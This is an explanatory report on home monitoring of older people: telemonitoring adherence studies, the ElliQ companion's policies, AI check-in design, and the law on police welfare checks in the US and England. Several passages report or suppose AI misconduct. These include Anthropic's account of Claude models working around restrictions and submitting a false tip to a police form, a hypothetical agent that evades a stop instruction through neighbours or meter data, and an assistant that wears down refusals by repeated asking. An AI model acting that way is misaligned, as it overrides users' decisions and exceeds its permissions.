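Haynes, Tancredi and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death*, followed 538 people in California who had recently been in hospital with heart failure. Their average age was 71. Each was supposed to step on a wireless scale every day, because sudden weight gain can mean that fluid is building up. They did so on 53% of the days when they could have. For each extra day a patient used the scale in one week, the death rate was 19% lower the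 following week and the hospital admission rate was 11% lower. Scale use had no clear link with emergency department visits.

If the pattern holds across the whole range, a patient who goes from seven weigh-ins a week to none has more than four times the death rate the following week. Even so, nearly all of those who stopped weighing themselves were still alive a week later, because the average death rate was only roughly 4 per 1,000 patients a week (49 deaths in six months).

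Haynes and colleagues think the scale itself is unlikely to have protected anyone. They suggest a "healthy adherer effect", meaning that people who follow instructions tend to be healthier anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, because they compared each patient's good weeks with the same patient's bad weeks, which removes any fixed difference between careful and careless people. Their other suggestions fit better. A patient may feel too weak to get onto the scale, or may have stopped taking her tablets and following her diet at the same time. Although the researchers couldn't account for faulty scales or for calls that staff made after missed readings, they recommend that monitoring systems alert nurses to a drop in use as well as to a bad reading.

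Evidence from comparisons between different patients is weaker. Tan, See Tow and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Outcomes on Remote Monitoring Compliance in Patients With Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator*, studied 207 people in Singapore with implanted devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms. Of those whose devices sent fewer than two scheduled reports a year, 15.4% died during the study, compared with 6.9% of the others. The difference in deaths could be due to chance, though the difference in deaths and heart failure admissions combined probably isn't. But 29 of the 48 patients with Biotronik devices had at least two reports a year, compared with only 2 of the 33 with Boston Scientific devices. A missing report may therefore have at least as much to do with the equipment as with the patient.

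People who drop out may also have been sicker from the beginning. In *Patterns in the Use of Heart Failure Telemonitoring*, an analysis of a Dutch trial, 23% of the patients who didn't keep up their weigh-ins had been in hospital with heart failure in the six months before they joined, compared with 8% of those who did. *Predicting readmission of heart failure patients using automated follow-up calls* found more readmissions among patients who didn't keep to a programme of calls, but some of them may already have been back in hospital when they missed calls.

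Most patients in trouble don't go silent beforehand. In *Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care*, only 9 of 73 unplanned hospital admissions followed a week without any readings. Most silences are also false alarms. *Exploring two-way text messages for post-discharge follow-up and quality improvement* describes a service in rural Uganda that texted carers of children who had recently left hospital. Among the 4,551 carers who didn't reply, 0.7% reported a readmission, and three children had died. Among the 612 who replied that the child was no better, 2% reported a readmission and none a death, so that reply was a stronger warning of readmission than no reply.

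Nearly all these people stopped taking part without saying so, which is different from telling a device to stop. In the Ugandan service, 21 carers did unsubscribe from the messages, and the nurse still tried to phone them, but the published results don't give their children's outcomes separately. Someone who gives a clear spoken instruction will often have an ordinary reason. Even the heart failure patients weighed themselves less at weekends and in December, presumably because they had other things to do.

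A sudden change in someone's habits is more worrying. If a woman who has always chatted happily with the assistant tells it one morning to leave her alone, she might be depressed, in pain or coming down with an infection. That is a reason for someone she knows to ask her soon, in person, whether anything is wrong, but not to disregard her answer.

If the provider instead counted her refusal as a risk factor and multiplied her odds of an emergency by four, in line with the heart failure study, the estimated chance of an emergency each time her door stayed shut would rise from 1.9% to about 7%, and somebody would visit. She would get around 19 visits a year because she had asked people to stop checking on her. Residents who found this out would have good reason to unplug the sensor without telling anyone, and the provider would lose the door signal too. The multiplier also comes from recently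 discharged heart patients who stopped without explanation, and there is no evidence that it applies to a healthy woman who is tired of being asked how she is.

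## AI companions and automated callers that ask how you are

Unlike a door sensor, a talking companion can ask a woman why she wants it gone, and she may reply that she would happily answer one question a day as long as it comes after breakfast. ElliQ, a tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics, is one such companion. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) likens it to a contemporary desk lamp. It has no face, stands beside a touch screen and holds conversations using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. New York State began a pilot of ElliQ in 2022, and Washington State started paying for it in 2026 through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

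### A question that nobody answers

ElliQ starts conversations with its user, while most voice assistants wait for someone to speak to them. When its cameras and microphones detect that she is nearby, it may ask about her plans for the day, for instance. According to the FAQ on ElliQ's website, a ring of light shows that it is listening, and it shuts off its microphones if she doesn't reply within a few seconds. It stays silent at night unless she calls it.

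The FAQ doesn't mention an alert when a user leaves a question unanswered. ElliQ can notify the user's primary contact, often a relative, if she asks for help. With her explicit consent, it also tells that person about changes in her condition, such as pain or feeling unwell. But it isn't an emergency device, and under Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023) she can't use it to reach 911. In an emergency it encourages her to contact her caregiver, which she can't do if she is unconscious.

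A user who tells ElliQ to stop asking therefore loses little protection against a sudden collapse, because the device probably wouldn't have called anyone. Her family does lose what she might have told it, such as a pain in her chest on Tuesday that she wouldn't have mentioned to them until the weekend. That loss matters, but it is a weak reason to override her. The greater danger is that her daughter misunderstands the device. ElliQ's page for families advertises "peace of mind" from a connected app, and a daughter could easily take a quiet app to mean that her mother is well. The provider should tell the daughter plainly that silence doesn't set off an alert.

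An automated telephone call can instead be used to detect when someone doesn't answer. Its designer has to decide what counts as no answer and whom to alert. A service that counts only completed conversations as answers would treat a woman who hangs up in irritation like one who can't reach the phone, and might send her daughter to check on her unnecessarily. The table below sets out a more careful scheme.

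| What happens | What it shows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The phone rings out | She may be out, in the bath or on the floor | Ring again, try a second number, then tell the contact she chose |
| Voicemail picks up | Nothing about how she is | Treat it as ringing out |
| She answers and hangs up | She is probably awake and able to use the phone | Alert nobody, and have a person ask her later whether she wants the calls |
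| A visitor answers | Somebody is there who can look in on her | Ask to speak to her, without giving the visitor any health details |
| She says "don't ring again" | She is awake and can speak | Explain once what will end, then stop |

In the last case, the service also has to remove her from the schedule. If it only ends that call and rings again the next morning, her decision not to pick up will look like an emergency.

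### Declining, switching off and cancelling

ElliQ's FAQ tells users they don't need to turn the device off, because it sleeps at night. It explains how to switch on the robot and the tablet, which have separate power buttons, but not how to switch them off. It also doesn't mention any message to the user's contact if the user switches ElliQ off or unplugs it.

A power cut can also silence ElliQ without anyone wanting it to. The tablet screen stays on during the cut, but the device doesn't fully work again until someone presses its power button. A user who doesn't know this may think it has just gone quiet. From a distance, her daughter can't tell a power cut from a refusal. The provider could tell them apart if ElliQ regularly sent a message confirming that it was working (a heartbeat signal) and recorded when someone switched it off by hand. If the device goes silent unexpectedly, the provider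 should ask the user before telling her daughter.

Switching ElliQ off does not delete the information it has already collected. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) lets users withdraw consent at any time. If a user tells customer support that she is withdrawing consent, the company deletes her personal information, except what it needs for legal reasons. If she just stops using the service, the company keeps her information for at least six years. Telephone support is open only on weekdays from nine to five, Eastern Time. Someone who tells the robot on a Saturday to stop listening to her has probably not withdrawn consent as the policy requires, although she could reasonably believe that she has.

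The company could let ElliQ pass on the request. Its terms already allow users to give notice through the device that they don't want to renew their subscription. This is useful because a relative can buy the subscription and name someone else as the user. The robot remains on loan, and the company charges $1,500 if it isn't returned, so a user who throws it away may also end up arguing with the relative about the charge.

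The company's documents also differ on what ElliQ records. According to the FAQ, its cameras don't record users except for video calls and selfies. The privacy policy allows the company to collect text, audio and video from users' conversations with ElliQ, as well as their location and how long they take to respond. These statements could both be true if the video comes only from calls and selfies, but a user can't tell from the policy whether it does. The FAQ also describes the company as compliant with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, whereas the policy states that HIPAA doesn't apply to the service but that the company tries to follow its rules anyway.

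The most important difference concerns reporting. In the FAQ, the company promises to share certain information with relatives only if the user explicitly tells it to. In the policy, it reserves the right to share personal information, with or without notice, in an emergency or if it believes in good faith that this would protect someone's safety. It doesn't commit to doing so. Users therefore can't be sure that the company will keep information from their relatives, or that it will alert anyone when they need help. The company needs some discretion because nobody can list every emergency in advance, but it could at least name the likely cases and tell the user whom it would contact.

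### What the ElliQ team promises

Berlinger and colleagues examine Intuition Robotics' code of ethics and two related documents. Two of the seven authors, product lead Gili Ilan and chief executive and co-founder Dor Skuler, work for the company. According to the paper's disclosures, two of its authors helped write the documents it analyses. The paper closely examines the team's aims but includes no observations of ElliQ in people's homes, so it can't show how well the robot fulfils those aims.

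The code opens with the statement that "the wishes of the user guide all interactions and decision making." It commits ElliQ to limiting how often it approaches the user each day, though it gives no number, and to sharing data only with "explicit and specific permission". If a caregiver suggests a goal, such as walking more, ElliQ asks the user and promotes the goal only if she agrees. Health professionals can set some goals directly, including medication instructions, but only after the user has connected ElliQ to them. Under these rules, the daughter of the woman in the kitchen could propose three questions a day, and the woman could refuse them.

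A principle the company added in 2026 is less clear. It requires ElliQ always to act in the user's best interest and to let her wishes govern its unprompted recommendations "when possible", but the code doesn't define that phrase. If a woman has capacity and says no, following her wishes is nearly always possible, but someone who thinks the questions are good for her could use the phrase to justify continuing them.

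The team also discussed what it called "the AI's loyalty", including whether a caregiver who had paid for the robot should have a claim on the data it holds. It decided that the user should control her own data, which is the right answer when a daughter owns the account. But Skuler says the team asked, "What kind of AI would we trust to live alongside our own parents?" That question takes the child's point of view, and in Berridge and Wetle's interviews the children liked monitoring more than their mothers did. The team might have got different answers if it had asked what kind of AI its members would want reporting on them at 85.

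Berlinger and colleagues want developers to keep companions distinct from surveillance devices, and to ask permission before a companion monitors anyone's health. That distinction is hard to maintain when a companion can monitor people through conversation. The trade publication The Robot Report describes how ElliQ uses natural conversation to score everyday abilities such as cooking and paying bills, which gerontologists call instrumental activities of daily living, and uses its camera to assess balance and fall risk. A chat about lunch can therefore be a check-in, a source of data for the scores and possibly the basis of a report. When a user says "stop asking me about my cooking", she may be tired of the subject, or she may have realised that the companion is scoring her answers. She needs to know about the scoring before she can choose whether to end the questions, the scoring or any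 reports.

### Negotiation and pressure

An assistant built on a language model can respond to a stop instruction better than a pendant or a water meter. It can ask the woman what she means by "stop", explain what she would lose, and offer one call a week or a neighbour as the contact, as a good carer would.

The same abilities let it talk her out of her decision. Intuition Robotics acknowledges in its code that users often trust and follow ElliQ's unprompted recommendations. An assistant can also keep asking indefinitely. If, for illustration, each attempt to change her mind had a 5% chance of making her agree just to end the conversation, and the assistant made three attempts a day, the chance that she had given in at least once after ten days, or 30 attempts, would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Her agreement would then reflect how often the assistant asked more than what she wanted.

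A designer can distinguish negotiation from pressure by looking at what the assistant adds when it asks a second time. "Would you prefer a call on Sundays?" offers the woman something new. "Are you sure? I do worry about you" only makes refusing more unpleasant, and does so by claiming a feeling. "Your daughter will be upset" is harder to classify. It may be true, and the woman may want to take it into account, but her daughter can tell her so herself, and an assistant that has learned which relative to mention can use that to pressure her.

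Negotiation also has to end. The assistant could explain the consequence once, offer one or two alternatives, and then accept the woman's answer without raising the subject again the next day. A daily limit on requests isn't enough, because one request every morning is still 365 a year. The assistant might ask again after a fall, or on a date she has picked. Stopping the questions should also be as easy for her as restarting them.

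The assistant has good reason to listen to how a person refuses a check-in, because speech can show that something is wrong. Slurred words or a sudden inability to follow a simple question may be signs of a stroke or an infection. But ill-fitting dentures can also blur speech, and poor hearing or a loud television can lead to odd replies. ElliQ speaks only English, so a woman who returns to her first language when tired may seem confused to it when she isn't. If software wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary conversations, a person who had three a day would be falsely flagged about once a week.

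An assistant can also miss trouble if it takes a cheerful answer at face value. If a woman says, "I'm wonderful, I've been on the floor since breakfast," the assistant needs to notice that she has been on the floor. Someone who says "stop" while a friend is in the room may only want the assistant to stop discussing her bladder while the friend is there.

If her speech suggests a stroke and she can't give a clear answer, the assistant should seek help at once, because the danger is immediate. If she only seems muddled, it can ask an open question, such as what she has been doing this morning, and then put her through to someone who knows her. Neither case establishes that she lacks capacity, so her instruction to stop checking on her should stand unless someone who has talked to her finds that she didn't understand it.

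### Whom the agent should work for

Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked 34 people where the limits of such help should lie: 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, nine people with memory problems and nine relatives who cared for them. They recruited most participants from senior centres in low-income areas. In sessions of about an hour, participants discussed short illustrated stories. In one, Felix, who has memory problems and has wandered off before, tries to leave the house while his wife is shopping. The agent locks the door and sends her a message.

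Healthy participants wanted an agent that stayed in the background and followed their instructions. People with memory problems were more willing to let it take the initiative, and several wanted it to tell their families if they began making serious mistakes. They also hoped it would speak for them when they no longer could. Relatives wanted control because they felt responsible for the person's welfare, and some insisted on making the final decision.

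The people with memory problems wanted a more active agent, but one that still worked for them rather than for their families, including when other people were making decisions about them. One 70-year-old woman thought the agent should be "part of your legal paperwork" and that people should settle its instructions while they still had their mental faculties. This resembles the advance agreement in Louis's case. If the woman in the kitchen gave her assistant such a role and her daughter later tried to bring back the three daily questions, the assistant would remind the daughter of what her mother had chosen and why.

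Both groups of older people also worried about being reported on. A 71-year-old woman with memory problems feared that the agent would "rat you out" to her children about her driving, although she also thought it wise to adopt one before her memory got worse. Others welcomed questions. One 64-year-old with memory problems suggested a daily check on her memory, which is close to what the woman in the kitchen can't stand.

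The study has several weaknesses as a guide to what people with dementia want. Participants chose their own group. Only one of the nine people in the memory group had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, while seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems in the questionnaire. Those in the memory group gave their views alongside the relative who cared for them, which may have discouraged complaints about being watched. The stories used the word "bot" because people with memory problems had reacted badly to "AI" and "agent" in a trial run. All the participants were judging an imaginary device, and had never had to tell it to stop.

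Some participants saw the agent as neutral. An 80-year-old called it "objective", unlike a son who might be trying to take away her freedom. A 73-year-old woman thought her 92-year-old mother-in-law, who wouldn't stop driving, might take advice from it because it was "like a stranger". This could spare a family some painful arguments. But if the son has written the agent's instructions, it is no more neutral than he is, and his mother may give in to it because she doesn't know he wrote them. The agent should tell her who set the rule it is following.

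Chang and colleagues note that researchers know little about how an agent's affiliation (whom it works for) affects people's willingness to adopt it. They suggest that the agent's role should change as the person declines, from tool to coach and later to advocate. The timing of that change is crucial for a stop instruction, because an agent that infers decline from a few muddled conversations may start giving more weight to a daughter's wishes on the same day her mother tells it to stop. A person should instead decide when the role changes, under terms the user accepted earlier, and the user should be told when it happens.

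### General assistants that can contact someone

People also confide in general-purpose chatbots, which developers didn't design for eldercare. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out one way for such a system to tell another person about a risk. The feature deals only with self-harm, and adults choose whether to use it:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
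2. If automated systems detect that she may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact, and encourages her to reach out to that person herself.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in. It contains no chat details or transcripts.

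The user can remove her contact at any time. OpenAI's announcement mentions no waiting period, so her decision to stop the reporting overrides her earlier choice to allow it, even though people in a crisis may be the most likely to want the contact removed. Some users might prefer a binding arrangement like that of Ulysses, but more people may be willing to name a contact if they can remove it later.

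Home monitoring could borrow most of this design. The older person picks the contact, hears about the alert before it goes out and knows how little it will contain, and a human checks the system's assessment. The contact also has to agree, which helps avoid sending alerts to an outdated number. But the feature relies on what someone has typed, so it can't help a person who falls silent. A review of up to an hour would also be far too slow for a stroke, and it could leave a person who has fallen on the floor for an hour, the threshold for a long lie. A home service would need human reviewers who answer within seconds, as the operators in Wuxi did, or a rule that skips the review when the person is completely unresponsive.

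OpenAI developed the feature from its alerts for parents of teenagers. A teenager's alerts go to a parent or guardian, while adults choose their own contact. An eldercare software provider would be treating a mother like a minor, without anyone having assessed her capacity, if it made her daughter the contact because the daughter pays for the account and the mother needs looking after.

An agent that can send emails and fill in forms may also work around an instruction to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, and got round restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't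 complete a task as given.

None of these cases involved home care, but the same pattern could occur there. A daughter might tell an agent to check every day that her mother is all right, and her mother might then tell it to stop asking. A persistent agent might treat her refusal as an obstacle and write to the neighbour or look up her electricity use instead, obeying her literally while still checking on her. Anthropic is changing its training to reduce such behaviour. A provider can add a more dependable safeguard by keeping permissions outside the language model, so that a stop instruction removes the agent's access to the contact list or the meter readings. ElliQ already has one limit of this kind, since it can't access a user's financial data even if she asks it to.

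### The false tip in Philadelphia

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. On 18 July 2026 the model submitted a baseless report through the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

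The site marked the submission as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records. The spam filter prevented a false lead from wasting detectives' time or distressing a family, but it also meant that the police didn't notice that an AI had written to them.

The incident shows that a well-formed report can have no factual basis. A message that an 82-year-old woman is confused and not answering would sound just as plausible if the assistant had misheard her or invented a detail, and it could bring officers to her door (a later section covers what they may do there). The incident doesn't show how often a home assistant would raise a false alarm, because the model wasn't monitoring anyone or responding to a concern about anyone.

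A true report could be lost in the same way. If an assistant emails a warden or fills in a council's web form, a filter may discard the message while the assistant records that it has told someone. The woman would be on the floor with no one coming, and her daughter, seeing "alert sent" in the app, might not ring. An assistant should therefore treat an alert as delivered only when a person has acknowledged it, and try the next contact if nobody does. It should also keep a copy of what it sent and the words that prompted it, where the woman can read them and correct mistakes.

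## Case v. Montana and the law of welfare checks

When a home assistant alerts the police that an older woman isn't answering, officers may do a welfare check, which means going to her home to find out whether she is safe. They can knock as any visitor can, but if nobody opens the door, they need a legal basis for going in. In the United States, the leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana*, decided on 14 January 2026. The case concerned a suicide threat rather than a monitoring device, but its rule also covers medical emergencies in the home.

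### The phone call and the shooting

According to Howe's *Court finds police properly entered man's home despite absence of a warrant*, the events began in Anaconda, Montana, in 2021, when William Case called his former girlfriend and said he was going to kill himself. He said he would get a note, and she heard a click like someone cocking a gun. When she said she would call the police, he answered that he would shoot them too. Then she heard a pop, followed by silence. She shouted his name, got no answer, called 911 and drove to his house.

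Three officers met her there. They knew that Case had abused alcohol, had threatened suicide before, and had once apparently tried to provoke the police into killing him. They knocked and yelled through an open window, but nobody replied. They shone their flashlights inside and saw empty beer cans, an empty holster and a notepad that they took to be the suicide note.

About 40 minutes after arriving, the police went in with long guns and a ballistic shield. Case was hiding in a bedroom closet. As an officer entered the room, Case threw open the closet curtain, holding a black object that looked like a gun, and the officer shot him in the abdomen. Case survived. Another officer found a handgun in a laundry basket next to where Case had stood. A jury convicted Case of assaulting a police officer, and he appealed, arguing that the police had entered his home illegally.

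### What the police need to know before they enter

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts presume that entering a home without a warrant is unreasonable. Emergency aid is one exception. In Case v. Montana, the Supreme Court unanimously held that police don't need a warrant when they have an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that a person in the home is badly hurt or soon will be. Courts consider whether everything the officers knew made that belief reasonable, so sincere worry alone isn't enough. Once inside, officers may do only what the emergency and their own safety require.

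The wording comes from *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006). Officers who had come about a noisy party saw through a kitchen window a teenager fighting with several adults. He punched one of them, who spat blood into the sink. The Court allowed the officers to go in and stop the fight. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), a wife reported that her husband was suicidal. He talked to officers on his porch and agreed to go to hospital. After he left, they went in and took his two handguns. The lower courts had approved this as "community caretaking", the everyday help police give the public, such as dealing with broken-down cars. The Supreme Court ruled that this role did not justify entering a home when nobody inside needed emergency help.

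Case wanted the Court to require probable cause, the standard for most searches and arrests. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case* (2026) explains that probable cause means a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime, which can be less than an even chance. The justices objected that this standard belongs to criminal investigation. Judges have worked out its meaning in cases about drugs and other evidence, and those cases offer little help in deciding whether a silent man has shot himself.

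The Court also rejected the Montana Supreme Court's looser test, which let police enter if specific facts would lead an experienced officer to *suspect* that someone needed help. That test resembles the "reasonable suspicion" standard for briefly stopping a person in the street. Entering a home is a much greater intrusion, and *Brigham City* required a reasonable basis for *believing* that there was an emergency. The justices decided that the officers in Anaconda had such a basis, so Case's conviction stood.

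The ruling gives little guidance for less dramatic calls. The UNC School of Government's *Case v. Montana Attempts to Clarify the Emergency Aid Exception* (2026) gives the example of an anonymous report of a drug overdose. An officer finds a car in the driveway and nothing obviously wrong, and nobody answers the door. According to the article, *Case* doesn't settle whether the officer may go in. An automated alert about an older person will often leave the police in much the same position.

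### When the visit is the danger

Case argued that the officers had created the main danger, because they knew he might provoke them into shooting him. The Court treated this as one circumstance among several, outweighed by the signs that he had already shot himself or soon would.

Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wrote separately about this danger. She cited research finding that people with serious mental-health conditions are seven times as likely as the general population to be killed during police interactions, and a report that officers shot and killed 178 people they had been called to help over two years. Neither figure measures the risk of visiting a woman who has missed a check-in, but someone with dementia who wakes to find armed strangers in her hallway may react in ways that officers misread. Sotomayor suggested that it may sometimes be more reasonable for officers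 to talk from a distance or by phone first, or to bring in relatives, neighbours or mental-health professionals.

One of her examples started with a medical alarm. In *Chamberlain v. City of White Plains*, Judges Sack and Hall (2020) took the facts from the allegations of the dead man's son and from audio and video recordings. At about five in the morning on 19 November 2011, Kenneth Chamberlain, a 68-year-old former Marine with a mental illness who lived alone, set off his alarm button by accident. The operator couldn't reach him through the device and reported a medical alert to the city, which sent an ambulance and the police.

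Officers banged on Chamberlain's door, and he pressed the button again to report them. He told them and the operator dozens of times that he was "okay" or "fine". The operator called the police to cancel the visit, but the dispatcher replied that the officers would go in anyway. The officers got the door open a few inches, enough to see that he didn't need medical help. His niece, who lived in the building, offered to talk to him, but they refused. Chamberlain became terrified, had flashbacks to his military service and pushed a knife through the gap. After more than an hour, the officers took the door off its hinges and shot him dead.

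A jury found for an officer the family had sued for excessive force. In 2020 the appeals court revived other claims, including unlawful entry, as Law & Crime's *Court Overturns Qualified Immunity in Police Killing of Marine Corps Veteran* reports. Sack and Hall applied the probable-cause test that the Supreme Court has since rejected. On the alleged facts, though, the officers would probably fail the new test too, because they had seen for themselves that there was no medical emergency before they forced their way in.

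Chamberlain's alarm company couldn't stop the police visit it had started. A monitoring service should therefore try the person again, and then her neighbour or daughter, before it calls the police, unless the signs point to something like a cardiac arrest. If it does call them, it should keep the line open and immediately pass on anything that suggests a false alarm.

### Four reports an AI might make

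The Supreme Court did not consider monitoring devices in *Case*, so the answers below apply its test by reasoning and are not settled law.

A report of **a detected fall with no reply** gives the police a positive sign that someone may be hurt, but most fall alarms are false. In the Boston nursing-home study, 17 of 128 alarms (about 13%) were for real falls, which is odds of 17 to 111. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who has fallen fails to answer both the phone and the door 80% of the time, and someone who hasn't fallen fails to answer 10% of the time. Silence then multiplies the odds of a real fall by eight, to 136 to 111, which is a probability of 55%.

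Not every fall causes a serious injury, but a long wait on the floor can. The Congressional Research Service notes that an earlier Supreme Court ruling did not require "ironclad proof" of a serious injury. Entry would probably be lawful if the device also showed that she was at home and still on the floor. It would be harder to justify if the only evidence was a jolt to a watch that might now be lying on a table.

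Officers should also use any easy way to learn more. The UNC School of Government describes a 2025 federal appeal, *United States v. Giambro*, in which an elderly man had said his wife was dead and police entered his home to check on her. The judges found no sign of a continuing emergency and criticised the police for not talking to the man or his son first. If a daughter has a camera in the hall or a neighbour has a key, officers who break down the door without calling that person may have trouble defending their decision.

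In *State of New Jersey v. Cesar Albert Vargas* (2013), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that police had unlawfully entered a tenant's home to check on him because there was no reasonable sign of an emergency. His landlord hadn't been able to reach him for two weeks, his mailbox was full, his rent was late, and his car was covered in pollen and had flat tyres. The police found marijuana, but not the tenant. The trial judge had pointed out that the same evidence was consistent with a holiday, a business trip or a sick relative.

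If two weeks of silence didn't justify the entry in *Vargas*, two days of a shut door will rarely be enough by themselves. In the earlier illustration, the chance of an emergency behind a shut door was 0.6% to 1.9%, depending on how often emergencies happen. But *Vargas* doesn't rule out every entry after a long silence. The state had conceded that there was no emergency, and the landlord knew nothing about the tenant's habits and hadn't rung the tenant's emergency contact. The police would have a much better case if the silent person were 88 and usually went out for bread every morning, her coat and stick were visible through the window, and neither her daughter nor the local hospitals knew where she was.

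**A missed check-in after a stop instruction.** Suppose the woman with the kitchen assistant says "stop asking me" on Monday, and on Tuesday the assistant asks anyway and she says nothing. Her silence is consistent with her instruction, so it is very weak evidence that she is hurt. If the assistant reports only that she "failed to respond to a scheduled check", the officers won't know about that explanation and may force the door. The report needs to include the stop instruction, when she gave it and any sign of activity since.

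Her instruction may also directly affect the legal position. In a separate opinion in *Case*, Justice Gorsuch traced the emergency exception to an old common-law rule that lets a private citizen enter another's property to prevent serious harm. As he quotes it, the rule doesn't apply if the rescuer knows, or has reason to know, that the person he wants to help is unwilling. A provider might read this as barring police entry whenever someone has refused monitoring.

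That reading goes too far. No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, and he agreed that the police could enter Case's house, although Case had threatened to shoot any officers who came. Gorsuch doesn't explain how the exception for unwilling people fits that result. A woman who is tired of questions also hasn't said she would refuse an ambulance after a stroke. If she has clearly told the assistant, "If I fall, don't send anyone," the police need to know that too. Her instruction wouldn't necessarily stop them from entering, but it would give them a strong reason to speak to her through the door first.

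**A stop instruction alone** gives the police no basis for entry. It shows that the woman is awake and can speak, and wanting to be left alone doesn't mean an adult is in danger. In *Reed v. Campbell County* (2023), another appeal that the UNC School of Government summarises, a neighbour had reported a possible domestic argument and a man refused to let officers in without a warrant. They forced their way in, and the appeals court let his lawsuit go ahead because neither the vague call nor anything at the scene pointed to continuing danger. The answer would change if the woman had said that she wanted to die or had taken all her tablets. Her words would then be evidence of an emergency, and the assistant should report them exactly.

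### England and Wales: life or limb

In England and Wales, section 17(1)(e) of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets a constable enter premises without a warrant to save "life or limb" or prevent serious damage to property. Courts have read this power narrowly.

The Law Gazette's *Assault on constables* reports the main ruling, from 2010. A neighbour had called the police about a disturbance, but officers saw no sign of one when they arrived. The householder, Mr Syed, said he had argued verbally with his brother, then became evasive and tried to end the conversation. The officers told him they could enter if they feared for the welfare of anyone inside. Mr Syed spat at one officer and headbutted the other, and magistrates convicted him of assaulting constables in the execution of their duty.

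In *Syed v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the High Court overturned the conviction because the officers had no right to enter and so were not carrying out their duty. Concern for someone's welfare was "too low a test" for entry. According to a passage quoted in a summary of the case, Parliament meant to allow forced entry only where officers feared that something serious, such as a serious injury, had happened or was likely to happen. Refusing to answer questions therefore doesn't give the police a right to come in, and the same reasoning should protect someone who refuses to answer a machine.

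A later case shows how the rule works once officers are inside. Police heard shouting from a flat in Chester and went in, expecting a domestic dispute, but found a woman alone, screaming at imaginary people. Lady Justice Macur (2020), in *Nassinde v Chester Magistrates Court*, upheld their decision to stay because they reasonably believed that she might seriously harm herself. She also confirmed that people may resist police trespass in their homes even if the officers' "welfare concerns" are genuine. In her account, officers who reasonably suspect a danger to someone's health may go in to investigate, but they must leave if there is no evidence of a risk of imminent serious bodily harm, unless the occupant lets them stay.

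Her wording seems to make entry slightly easier than *Case* does, since the American justices rejected a test based on suspicion. In practice the four reports would probably turn out much the same. A detected fall followed by silence could justify breaking in, but a stop instruction could not. If officers got in and found the woman unhurt, they would have to leave when she told them to.

### Whether the police will come at all

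The power to enter a home helps someone lying on the floor only if the police come. Under the Right Care, Right Person policy, British police forces now turn down many requests for welfare checks so that health and social services handle them instead. Under a UK government policy paper, police should respond to a mental-health incident to investigate a crime, or when there is a real and immediate risk to someone's life or of serious harm.

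The College of Policing's *Policy considerations* (2023), a guide for forces writing their own policies, lists requests that police may refuse after adopting the approach. These include checking on someone who has missed a health appointment, has stopped engaging with services, isn't where they're expected to be, or may not have taken their medication. Police may also refuse to monitor someone for a service that has no weekend staff. A missed check-in resembles several of these cases, so a provider that plans to call whenever a customer doesn't answer may find that the police won't come.

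Police do not usually have a duty to protect someone from harm unless they have taken responsibility for the person or helped create the danger. The College of Policing's *Legal overview for RCRP* (2023) adds that they can also have a duty under human rights law, but only if the threat is present and continuing and doesn't depend on something else happening. The risk that a woman may fall now that her sensor is off therefore wouldn't qualify, but a report that she has fallen and isn't moving might.

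Even then, the control room may treat a fall as a medical matter for the ambulance service, which may give it low priority and be unable to open the door when it arrives. A key safe outside, or a neighbour with a key, could save hours. The guidance requires forces to tell callers clearly whether officers will attend, so an automated service can try someone else if they won't.

The policy is still spreading. Northern Ireland's police, who receive more than 35,000 calls of this kind a year, planned to apply it to welfare checks from 1 November 2026, according to 4ni's *PSNI To Roll Out Phase Two Of Right Care Right Person* (2026). It should reduce unwanted police visits to people who have simply stopped answering. But it also leaves checking on people who are in trouble to relatives and providers, many of whom can't get there quickly.

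### What social services can do when she says no

A worried daughter or provider can also report the woman to social services. The woman can't prevent the report, but if she has capacity she can generally refuse the help that follows. The next section covers the data-protection grounds for passing on her information.

In England, the Care Act 2014 requires a council to make enquiries if it reasonably suspects that an adult with care needs is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and can't protect herself because of those needs. Official guidance says neglect can include self-neglect. A social worker can visit, ask what she wants, and offer a different alarm or someone to help her wash. If she refuses a needs assessment, the council doesn't have to carry one out unless she is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, or she lacks the capacity to refuse and the assessment is in her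 best interests. Neither an enquiry nor an assessment obliges her to accept care.

The Care Act gives social workers no power to force their way in. In Wales, an officer can ask a magistrate for an order to enter and speak in private with an adult who may be at risk, to find out whether she is deciding freely. The order doesn't allow anyone to remove her. The High Court can also protect an adult who has capacity but whose choices someone else is controlling, such as a mother whose son bullies her into sending her carers away. A woman who tells a device to stop because it irritates her is in a different position, because no one else is controlling her choice.

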